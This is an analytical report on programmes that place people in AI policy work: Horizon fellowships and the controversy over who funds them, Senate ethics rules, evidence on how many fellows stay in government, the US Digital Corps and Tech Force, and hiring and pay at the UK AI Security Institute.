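The executive branch is largely closed to non-citizens, though think tanks can hire anyone with permission to work in the United States. The Rapid Response Fellowship accepts only citizens and prefers people who hold or have held a security clearance.

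### The Rapid Response Fellowship

The regular fellowship takes almost a year from application to first day. Horizon designed the Rapid Response Fellowship for federal offices that need help with AI security sooner. It recruits people who can be useful at once, including former officials, and skips the months of training. Applicants had until 22 July 2026, and Horizon wanted placements to begin as soon as possible. The posts are full-time and last a year (fundsforNGOs, *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)*, 2026). Most are in Washington, though a few fellows may work remotely or from an agency's office in another city.

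The high salaries depart from Horizon's earlier thinking. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that the programme attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Ordinary fellows' pay rose slowly at first, reaching $113,000 in the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing on an effective altruism website. It then rose by 15% for 2027. A Rapid Response fellow with similar experience gets at least $40,000 more than the 2027 rate.

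The standard federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, so a Rapid Response senior fellow who wanted to stay on as an ordinary civil servant would take a pay cut of more than $50,000. That may not matter if the aim is to get an office through a difficult year, but it would if the office came to depend on the fellow. The first placements are too recent to show how many fellows will stay.

### How many people Horizon has placed

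By January 2026, more than 80 Horizon fellows had received full-time placements, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service was training another 35, its largest cohort so far. If all 35 found hosts, the total is now at least 115. Horizon also supported more than 1,000 people through events, career advice and headhunting. It attributes "many dozens" of job moves to this support, but it can claim much less credit for them than for the placements, because talking to an adviser is a small part of a job search. The Career Accelerator's participants are a separate group.

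Horizon said the main obstacle to expansion was a shortage of its own staff, rather than of hosts or candidates. Money must matter too, since 35 ordinary fellows would cost more than $5 million a year at 2027 rates.

#### Everyone finds a host

Horizon advertised a 100% placement rate in January 2026 and "nearly 100%" that summer. A single person could account for the change, because one unplaced fellow in a cohort of 35 would give a rate of 97%.

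The placement rate counts only people Horizon selected through interviews and a work test. Hosts also have a strong reason to accept fellows, since they get a trained specialist for a year without paying the salary. A rate near 100% therefore shows that offices want the people Horizon picks when someone else pays them, but it doesn't show that the same offices would have hired them with their own money.

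Some of the first class had already worked in policy. Joseph Keller had been a science policy fellow at a federal agency, then handled relations with Congress for the American Psychological Association. Krystal Jackson had been a fellow on CSET's cybersecurity project, and Open Philanthropy placed her on the same project. Both count as successful placements, though neither was new to policy. Max Katz is closer to the person Zwetsloot had in mind. He had a doctorate in physics and worked at the chip company NVIDIA, helping the Department of Energy use its supercomputers, before he went to work for Senator Martin Heinrich.

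#### Over 90% stay in policy

The reported outcomes for fellows have changed more than once. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, reported that all those who had finished were still in policy or public service. In 2025, Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* also gave a figure of 100%, but it counted alumni who had gone "to graduate programs" as well as those in policy posts. The 2026 figure is that "over 90%" of alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

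The fall to 90% may mean that more people left, or only that Horizon stopped counting graduate students. Either way, few people are involved. If 60 fellows had finished by then, a rate above 90% would mean at most five were missing from the count. Horizon gives neither the number of alumni nor the date it checked on them, so someone who took a policy job in the first month and left in the sixth could still be included. It also doesn't define "policy", which could cover a post at a think tank or in a company's government relations team. Its examples are all public bodies: the State Department, the Department of War and a national commission on biotechnology.

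GovAI's figure of 60% is lower than Horizon's, but it covers only longer-term AI governance roles, while Horizon counts any technology policy job. Horizon's fellows have also spent six months to two years working for an organisation that could hire them.

Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, all of whom said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. It didn't interview applicants Horizon had rejected, and said it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers.

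### Researchers and policy staff

Only part of the fellowship adds directly to research capacity. Of the first 15 fellows, ten worked on AI, and seven of those were at think tanks. Hadrien Pouget and Matt O'Shaughnessy went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where O'Shaughnessy studied strategies for governing new technologies. Di Cooke, who had been at GovAI, joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These fellows could publish under their own names, and other researchers could use what they wrote.

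If later cohorts had the same mix, about 37 of the first 80 fellows did AI work at think tanks, or roughly nine a year. That is a useful addition to a field of about 500 people, but counting all 80 fellows would more than double the program's apparent contribution to AI governance research. The mix may have changed since 2022, and some think-tank fellows probably spend more time on events and meetings than on research.

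Fellows in government do a different job from researchers. An aide in Congress may brief a senator before a hearing, read a draft bill overnight and answer questions from lobbyists, and almost none of this work is published. Zwetsloot's example of a success from the first year was a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free home tests and masks for COVID-19. The department may have struggled to fill that post, but it wasn't a research job.

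Some government fellows carry out studies, though their agencies decide whether to make the work public. One data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, examined whether the controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined.

Placements in government can help research indirectly. Someone who has seen how a committee uses evidence will probably write better reports for it later. Staff who understand the subject are also better readers of research. But a researcher who moves to a Senate office and stays there leaves research, even though Horizon rightly counts the move as a success.

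Junior fellows are eligible only for think tanks, so the least experienced fellows are the most certain to be placed in an organisation that does research. They have six months to learn to do research, unless Horizon renews their term. GovAI gives its fellows three months and its scholars a year.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's influence

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, repeated the main findings in Fortune. Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, direct Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. Each of the three had a fellow paid by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related subject. Senator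 Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a licensing plan for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. Open Philanthropy held views on the subject and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Lazzaro described the operation as an attempt by Silicon Valley to sway officials "quietly from the inside".

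The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the argument in 2025, this time focusing on controls on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

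#### What the evidence supports

The critics are right about who paid the fellows and where they worked. They have not produced a case where a donor told a fellow what to write, or where a fellow changed a bill against the senator's wishes. The Banks example rests on timing. A senator who is already worried about China has good reason to want a chip specialist, so the fellow's presence may be a result of the senator's views rather than their cause.

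But a donor can have influence without giving instructions. If a programme mostly attracts people who worry about catastrophic risks, their employers will hear a lot about those risks. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their opinions, and the first class partly supports this. Michael Yang, who had worked on algorithmic fairness, went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in public services, and Jackson had worked on bias in AI. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. These cases show some variety in the fellows' opinions, but nobody has surveyed the fellows to find out how much there is.

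Free staff also affect how an office divides its time. A senator's aide who covers technology, energy and transport may have only a few hours a week for AI. With a full-time fellow, the office can hold meetings, write letters and draft amendments on AI, while housing or child care gets no extra staff. This would happen even if the fellow had no agenda, because the donor has chosen the topic.

#### Horizon's reply

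Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning. Horizon takes no policy positions, and its fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain specific policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Zwetsloot also said that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of the companies because of what they had seen there.

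By the Examiner's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is good evidence against a charge of party bias, but it doesn't fully answer the original complaint, because members of both parties could hear the same view of AI from their fellows.

Horizon also points to its range of donors, which in 2023 included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But according to the Examiner, Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so that gift could have covered more than four years at the same rate.

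### Ethics rules for fellows

Lazzaro and the Examiner trace the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people who work in government. The House and Senate each have their own rules as well.

The House of Representatives bans private money for official work, with an exception for fellowships. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) requires that a fellowship mainly benefit the participant's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members of Congress shouldn't assign fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organisation. Members can choose their fellows but can't raise money for a programme that supplies fellows.

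The Senate requires more paperwork. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, an outside fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the same code of conduct as employees. The supervisor must report who pays the fellow, and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. Guidance from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) adds that well-paid fellows must disclose their finances. The threshold in 2021 was $132,552, slightly above an ordinary Horizon fellow's base salary for 2027. Unlike well-paid Senate employees, fellows don't have to report share trades promptly, which matters if a fellow comes from an AI company and owns its stock.

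These rules fit Horizon awkwardly because they were written for sponsors with interests of their own, and Horizon gains nothing obvious from a bill on chips. Its largest donor, Good Ventures, might gain, but the rules don't cover a sponsor's donors. Good Ventures has a strong interest in how governments treat AI, and Bass alleges that it also holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress and called it a conflict of interest. Good Ventures is a philanthropic foundation, so "industry" is an imprecise term for it, though less so if Bass is right about the shares.

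#### Missing forms

To check how well fellows follow the Senate rules, POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 supervisors' reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018. About 14% didn't name the source of the fellow's income, and about 14% left out the amount.

Many fellows had no forms on file with the Senate. POGO compared the Senate's files with a directory of former fellows published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). For 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, it found at least one of the two required forms for 42% of fellows and both for 30%. In the last year it checked, it found both for 50%. The House collected no such reports, so POGO couldn't make the same comparison there.

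Even a complete form might not identify a fellowship's funders. Fellows in another programme, run by an institute for Asian Pacific American political representation, had to name only the institute, although the programme's sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A Horizon fellow could likewise name Horizon on a Senate form and omit Good Ventures. The forms were also kept on paper in a Senate office, where few members of the public would see them.

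These checks ended four years before Horizon's first class, so they don't show whether its fellows file their forms. Horizon could remove much of the doubt by copying POGO, which sponsors congressional fellows itself. POGO publishes each fellow's stipend and host, bars fellows from work that would benefit POGO, and limits its contact with them to matters such as pay. Horizon could also publish a list of the donors who fund each cohort.

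### Older fellowships

Congress had been hosting outside specialists for almost half a century when Horizon began. AAAS's *Program History* dates its fellowships to 1973, when seven scientists went to congressional offices that faced increasingly technical legislation. AAAS now recruits far more fellows than Horizon, though most have no connection with AI. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, Alexander, the AAAS fellowship director, put the annual intake at 150 to 200.

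About 30 scientific societies work with AAAS, and some of them pay fellows in Congress. This can create a more direct conflict of interest than the one at Horizon. In 2016, a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society worked on a Senate energy bill while the society was lobbying for nuclear provisions that became part of it. POGO thought the arrangement appeared to break Senate rules, but didn't accuse the society of using the fellow to manipulate the bill. The Senate committee later hired the fellow.

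In the executive branch, the host agency may pay for its fellows. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had a contract with AAAS for its fellows between 2018 and 2022. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, is another regular host and has taken more than 395 fellows since 2000. Agency funding removes critics' concern about donors, but it makes the posts depend on the agency's budget. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, which ended its fellowships.

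AAAS was looking for private money by then. In its newsletter for former fellows, *May-June 2025* (2025), Alexander announced a pilot programme and invited private organisations to become partners. They would make AAAS less dependent on federal budgets but could expose it to the objections Horizon has faced since 2023.

TechCongress is a closer model for Horizon's congressional track. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, founded it to bring technologists into Congress, and its first fellows started in 2016. It also pays its fellows with philanthropic money. Horizon differs mainly in placing fellows in agencies and think tanks as well, which gives a fellow who dislikes one kind of work a chance to try another.

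AAAS's own figures show little about what such programmes achieve, although five decades of alumni should make it the best source of evidence. AAAS reports that 88% of alumni gained lasting professional connections and that 76% continued to advocate for a specific policy, but it doesn't show whom it asked or how many replied. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) says only that "many" fellows remain in policy while others go to universities, companies or non-profits. Neither the figures nor the release gives the share of fellows who stayed in government or compares fellows with the finalists who weren't selected.

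## Whether fellowships keep people in government

AAAS's figures don't cover finalists, but researchers at Harvard's People Lab, which studies the public workforce, have tracked them for four other American programmes. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compares the careers of fellows with those of finalists who never took part, covering 2,141 people in all. None of the four programmes specialises in AI, but no comparable study exists for Horizon or any other AI policy fellowship.

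The largest of the four, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, brought people with recent graduate degrees into federal agencies and prepared them for leadership. Govern For America sends recent graduates to public agencies around the country for two years, and the agencies pay the graduates' full cost, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Govern for America* (2023). Foster America recruits for child welfare agencies, and the Public Rights Project places lawyers in state and local government.

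### Comparing fellows with finalists

Finalists resemble fellows more closely than ordinary applicants do, since many applicants only fill in a form, but the two groups may still differ at the outset. Linos and colleagues deal with this through a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed rather than where each ended up. These invented numbers show how it works:

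| | In government before | In government after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20% | 80% | +60 points |
| Finalists | 25% | 55% | +30 points |

Subtracting the finalists' change from the fellows' change gives an effect of 30 points. The finalists' rise serves as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, for example because people finished their degrees or agencies hired more staff in a good year. The gap in the "after" column alone is 25 points, which ignores the finalists' head start.

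The method assumes that, without the fellowship, the fellows' share would also have risen by 30 points. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable if the two groups' careers moved in parallel for years before they applied. Researchers can check for this using data from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles. The data cover work and education for ten years before each person applied and up to nine years after, with an average of between 14 and 15 years per person.

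The 17 cohorts began in different years, some in better job markets than others. The journal version (Sciepura, Wall and Linos, Public Administration Review, July 2025) therefore uses a "staggered" form of the method. It counts time from the start of each person's cohort, so the first year after one fellowship lines up with the first year after another.

### Thirty points

In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a federal, state or local government job. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began, or about six years after the end of a two-year programme. The eight-year result comes only from older cohorts, because the newer ones started too recently.

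The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* adds that the effect doesn't seem to come from fellows being more likely to be employed or less likely to be in graduate school. Finalists mostly found other work, and were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector.

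Of the finalists who did not receive the fellowship, 57% still worked in government at some point afterwards. This figure covers a whole period, while the 30-point effect is for a single year, so the two cannot be added to conclude that 87% of fellows stayed. Horizon puts the share of its alumni in policy and government at over 90%, but if its effect were also 30 points, the programme would be responsible for only about a third of them.

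The 12 points in education and academia are a concern for research capacity. Some of the finalists in that category teach in schools or run university offices, but others presumably do research they would have given up for a government job. The study also counts a fellow who leaves an agency for a think tank as lost to government, although someone trying to build AI governance research might welcome that move.

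### Getting in or staying

In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos said the programmes were attracting people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere and "helping them stay". The lasting gap is consistent with that, but it would also appear if fellows left government as quickly as everyone else.

Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows and 50 of 100 finalists are in government a year after the programme, and that each year 10% of those remaining in each group leave and nobody new joins. Six years later, about 43 fellows and 27 finalists remain. The fellowship produced this 16-point gap by getting more people into government at the start, not by making anyone stay longer.

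The gap can also close either because fellows leave or because finalists enter government later by another route. In the second case, the fellowship partly brought forward a career that would have happened anyway, which is what Ryan Kidd says MATS mainly aims to do for technical researchers. The evidence that fellowships get people into government is much better than the evidence that they keep them there.

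Linos and colleagues don't claim to know why the programmes work. One likely reason is that they make it simpler to apply for government jobs. Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector, and applicants may face confusing rules and examinations. Fellows apply once and can be considered for many posts. Linos also mentions the support of a cohort and the prestige of the title, and Horizon offers all three advantages.

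Some programmes also give the agency a right to hire the fellow directly at the end, which Horizon can't offer. This right could account for a good part of the 30 points. To keep a Horizon fellow, the host must find both a vacancy and the money.

### What one additional official costs

The study doesn't include costs, so this is a rough estimate. If a donor spends $128,000 on each fellow for a year, enough for the $113,000 salary that Horizon offered for 2026 plus benefits, a hundred fellows cost $12.8 million. If 30 of them are in government the next year and would not have been without the fellowship, each additional official costs about $427,000.

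The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Effect in the year after | At $128,000 per fellow | At $150,000 per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | $427,000 | $500,000 |
| 15 points | $853,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 points | $1,280,000 | $1,500,000 |

The higher price is the minimum for an ordinary Horizon fellow in 2027. Neither column includes recruitment, training or other overheads. Fellowships in the study could last two years. If the second year is needed to produce the full 30 points, the cost per additional official doubles.

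For $427,000, a donor could instead pay a GovAI Research Scholar in Washington for three or four years. The fellowship is expensive by that comparison, which leaves out the value of the work fellows do during their year. If an office gets $128,000 worth of work out of each fellow, the fellowship is worth its cost even if none of them stays in government. The comparison also counts only the first year after the fellowship, which understates the benefit if the gap lasts longer. If the gap falls steadily from 30 percentage points in the first year to 10 in the sixth, a hundred fellows would add 120 years of government service in total, at about $107,000 a year, and the government would pay their salaries during that time.

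These sums apply to a donor like Good Ventures. An agency that pays its own fellows is mostly paying for work it needed anyway, so the extra cost of a Govern For America fellow may be small. Some of the 30 will also have displaced other candidates.

### How far to trust the comparison

In some programmes, a "finalist" is an applicant who didn't get an offer, but in the Presidential Management Fellows Program it was someone who had been selected and still had to persuade an agency to hire them. The Watson Institute's *Rachel Lowenstein Named Presidential Management Fellowship Finalist* describes a student at this stage, one of 417 people chosen from more than 6,300.

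Finalists of this kind who never became fellows had either failed to find an agency or stopped looking. If agencies turned them down, they may have been weaker candidates for any government job. If they withdrew because a consulting firm made a better offer, they had lost interest in government just as the comparison began. Difference-in-differences removes stable differences between the groups, but not a change of mind like this. Either would make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

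I would be surprised if they explained the whole gap, since 30 points is large.

 57% of the finalists did eventually work in government, so most of them can't have been unemployable there or uninterested in it.

Public profiles are an imperfect record of careers because people forget to update them and some officials in security posts keep theirs vague. If former fellows list their government jobs more reliably than finalists do, the estimate is too high. Mistakes that affect both groups equally would tend to make the difference between them look smaller.

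The result is harder to apply to AI. Someone who understands frontier models can often earn far more in a company than a child welfare specialist can. More finalists might give up on government, which would increase a fellowship's effect, but more fellows might also leave as soon as their term ended. The published 30 points is an average over four programmes, none of which selected for AI expertise, and the study didn't measure whether anyone did research.

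Applicant records can also answer questions about research careers. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studies 3,075 medical graduates who applied for research training at the National Institutes of Health during the Vietnam War.

### Technologists who served and left

Fellowships for technologists are closer to AI policy, but the evidence on them is less encouraging. Sarah Schacht, who collected her data while at Georgetown's Beeck Center, traced 438 people from three early programmes. According to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, only 76 of them (17%) were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship. About 20% had become suppliers to the government within two years.

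The Presidential Innovation Fellows, a federal programme, had the highest figure of the three, at 20%. But *Why Our Country Needs More Civic Tech Leaders* (2019), an article on a federal website, says that more than half of those fellows chose to stay in government. Both figures could be right if many fellows took one government job after the programme and then left. Horizon's 90% could likewise be much lower if measured two jobs later.

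Schacht had no comparison group, so her 17% doesn't contradict the Harvard team's 30 points. If only 5% of similar technologists would have been in government without a fellowship, the programmes raised the share by 12 points. She also couldn't trace a surprising number of former fellows online.

Her explanations are mostly practical. The programmes advertised a "tour of duty", which appeals to people who want a break from their usual career. Those who wanted to stay often began looking too late because they didn't know to start six to eight months before the end. On a twelve-month Horizon placement, that would mean starting around the fifth month.

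### The end of the Presidential Management Fellows

The government shut down the best-known programme in the Harvard study two months before the study came out. The White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), an executive order of 19 February, directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to end the Presidential Management Fellows Program promptly. By 10 March, agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025).

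The final rules took effect on 11 August (Department of the Interior, 2025). OPM cut the fellowship from two years to one and dropped its training requirements. Fellows who had already served a year had to move into a longer-term post by 31 December or leave federal service. Agencies could ask for up to 120 more days to process the paperwork. They alone decided whether a fellow had completed the programme, and their decisions could not be appealed to OPM.

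A fellow's chance of staying therefore fell sharply for reasons unrelated to the fellow's skill or motivation. The 30-point figure comes from a period when agencies were generally willing and able to keep the people they had trained, so it can't be used to predict what happens when an administration decides to shrink the workforce.

Recent hires outside the fellowships were also vulnerable, because agencies can dismiss staff more easily during their probationary period. The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 11 agencies and found that 19% of their probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15% of all employees. More than two-thirds of those who left did so voluntarily, though some may have expected to lose their jobs.

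### The US Digital Corps

The US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, survived the same year. The General Services Administration runs it and places fellows across the government. Fellows who complete the program can convert to a permanent career post, according to a US Digital Corps newsletter.

Its first cohort started in 2022. In June 2024, GSA (2024) reported that 97% had stayed for the full two years and that 95% of the graduates planned to remain in the civil service. A new class of 70, chosen from more than 2,000 applicants, arrived that August, and GSA (2024) expected more than 40 of them to work on AI-related projects.

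Six months later, GSA began dismissing recent hires, including a significant number of Digital Corps and Presidential Innovation fellows, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say* (2025). In March, after a court order, GSA withdrew dismissal notices and put the employees on administrative leave, Government Executive (2025) reported. This restored their jobs for at least a few weeks.

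The U.S. Digital Corps graduated 71 fellows in July 2026, its largest cohort so far. Kuang (2026), who directs the programme, writes in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of them, or about 62 people, were continuing in full-time government roles. That share is impressive, but it leaves out anyone who resigned or lost their post before graduating. If 90 people had started, for example, 62 would be 69% of them.

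Fellows typically serve about two and a half years, according to MeriTalk, so the graduating class of 2026 may include people from different intakes. The class was almost the same size as the 2024 intake, but that doesn't establish that few fellows dropped out. A list of everyone who started in 2024, with their employer two years later, would show how many left.

Working on an AI-related project in the Digital Corps is also different from studying how to govern AI. The graduates whose work featured at the ceremony had improved a medical research archive, built a dashboard for organ transplants and redesigned the website of FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use. But FedRAMP's rules affect which AI products agencies can buy, so a fellow there may learn a lot about how a technical standard works in practice.

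### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, ten months after ordering the end of one entry programme, the Trump administration launched a larger one, the US Tech Force. It aims to bring 1,000 early-career technologists into agencies for two years, with help from private companies. OPM has since set a goal that early-career workers make up at least 33% of the government's external hires, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026).

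The Tech Force took most of a year to get people into their jobs. By May 2026, it had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half of the target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official blamed the delay on lengthy onboarding. The director of FedRAMP wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave afterward. OPM says it will reach the target.

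The Tech Force is replacing only a small part of the technology workforce the government lost. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). That is 40 times the number of Tech Force recruits at work by November, and about 250 times the roughly 80 placements Horizon had made by January 2026.

The first recruits started in spring 2026 and will finish their two years in 2028, so nobody can calculate a retention rate yet. Congress may change the terms before then. A House bill from November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*. Presidential Management Fellows had a similar route, but OPM later gave those in their second year less than five months to use it.

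## The UK AI Security Institute as a research employer

Governments can also hire researchers directly, rather than host fellows whom others select and pay. Britain does this at the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, often before their release, and briefs ministers on the risks. It started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute at that year's Bletchley Park summit and got its current name in February 2025.

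### Staff and money

Until summer 2026, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's annual report (2026) put the institute's technical staff at over 100, compared with the over 30 the institute had reported earlier. According to its *About* page, the institute has a budget of £66 million a year, more than seven times what GovAI spent in 2025. At £105,000 each plus pension contributions, 100 technical staff would cost about £12 million a year, leaving most of the budget for policy and operations staff, computing and grants.

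In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify how many years the funding covers. The increase would raise the institute's annual budget by 45% if spread over four years, or nearly double it if spread over two.

Probably only a minority of the institute's staff do governance research. Of the seven research areas the institute gives as examples, five concern what models can do or how to keep them under control: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy. The other two are closer to governance. "Human influence" covers how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy, and "societal resilience" covers how to protect society as critical sectors adopt AI. The institute doesn't break down its staff by area. If a tenth of the technical staff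 worked on these two topics, that would be about ten people, roughly as many as GovAI has in longer-term research posts.

Some of the institute's jobs are hard to classify as either technical or governance research. In 2025 it advertised for a Research Scientist on its Strategic Awareness team, which uses technical evidence about where AI is heading to help the government prepare. Much of that work would count as governance research at GovAI.

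### Pay

Ordinary civil service salaries are too low to attract people whom AI companies also want, so the institute adds a "technical allowance" to the base salary. The figures below come from the institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for its cyber team. The last column uses the pension rate from the institute's *Careers* page, which is 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
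|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 | £11,800 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 | £14,100 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 | £18,300 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 | £22,200 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £22,200 |

The allowance is paid monthly, like the rest of the salary, but doesn't count towards the pension. So someone promoted from level 6 to level 7 gets at least £10,000 more in pay but no increase in their pension.

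The allowance also raises the salaries of everyone at level 5 and above past the one advertised for the institute's director. DSIT's *Director AISI*, the June 2026 advertisement for that job, offered a salary of £100,000 and a pension contribution of £28,970.

A governance researcher's pay depends heavily on whether the institute classifies the post as technical. At level 4, a technical researcher earns about as much as a well-paid GovAI Research Scholar. If a policy analyst of the same grade received only the base salary of £48,540, they would earn less than the annual equivalent of a GovAI fellow's stipend.

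How a post is classified also affects who is eligible. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas. Applicants for other posts must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. A Brazilian political scientist could therefore apply to be a research scientist on the Strategic Awareness team but couldn't take a policy job without settled status or another qualifying link. Security vetting further restricts who can be hired. The usual checks require about two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A 2025 post on chemical and biological risks, reposted on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, required a clearance that is largely restricted to British nationals.

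### Hiring without an open competition

British departments must normally fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes time. The specialists the institute wanted expected faster hiring. In their fields, the process from application to first day normally takes a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

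The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 the institute approached the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that approves these exceptions. DSIT argued that the team had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people for specified kinds of role without an open competition, provided it followed agreed steps such as technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the limit on recruits and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

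The Commission doesn't report how long hiring now takes. Candidates for the institute's technical roles still face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, which would be hard to fit into a week. Even a month or two would be fast compared with the wait for a GovAI fellowship.

When the institute skips open competition, people outside its network may never hear about a post, and the public can't easily check who got it. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves, but only at Pay Band 2 (director) and above. Most research appointments are well below that grade.

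Exceptions are also time-limited. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised a post as "Temporary (not fair and open)" for 12 to 24 months, also open to people on loan or secondment. In another advertisement, which Tech Nation reposted as *Cyber Security researcher*, it asked for at least 24 months and at least four days a week. That length is similar to a GovAI Research Fellow's first contract and much shorter than the civil service career people often imagine.

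### Secondments

Researchers can try government work without resigning by going on secondment, as some GovAI scholars have done. The institute accepts secondees but warns that their benefits may differ from those of direct employees. The best-documented British scheme in this area is a fellowship with placements in AI and other subjects, which DSIT ran while it was the institute's parent department.

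Fellows join a team for two or three days a week over 12 months, according to DSIT. They must already have an employment contract and stay on their employer's payroll. In a brochure for a later round, DSIT also requires a direct affiliation with a partner body such as the British Academy or techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Freelancers and people between jobs can't apply, so the scheme doesn't help someone who needs a transition grant.

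The department reimburses the employer, but only up to the equivalent civil service pay band, according to techUK's *DSIT opportunities*. Suppose a university pays a professor £90,000 and the equivalent civil service salary is £70,000. If she spends half her week in government, the university pays £45,000 for that time and gets £35,000 back, a loss of £10,000. It also has to find someone to teach her course.

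The process is slower than the institute's own hiring. In 2025, applications closed on 3 June, interviews ran until mid-July, and DSIT decided in late summer so that background checks could finish before an autumn start.

#### Terms, ideas and conflicts of interest

The home employer, the host and the secondee should settle the terms in writing. Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme* recommends that secondees on its own exchange scheme stay on their home organisation's terms and conditions. In principle, this makes the return simple because the job never ended. A career break is riskier. The government's *Talent mobility guidance* defines it as a temporary pause in employment, including all salary and benefits.

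A secondment agreement should specify who owns the intellectual property an academic creates, and whether she can keep using it after she returns to her university. British law usually gives an employer the rights to what its staff create in the course of their work, and the university still employs her during the secondment. If she designs a new test for AI models in a government office, both the university and the government could have a claim to it.

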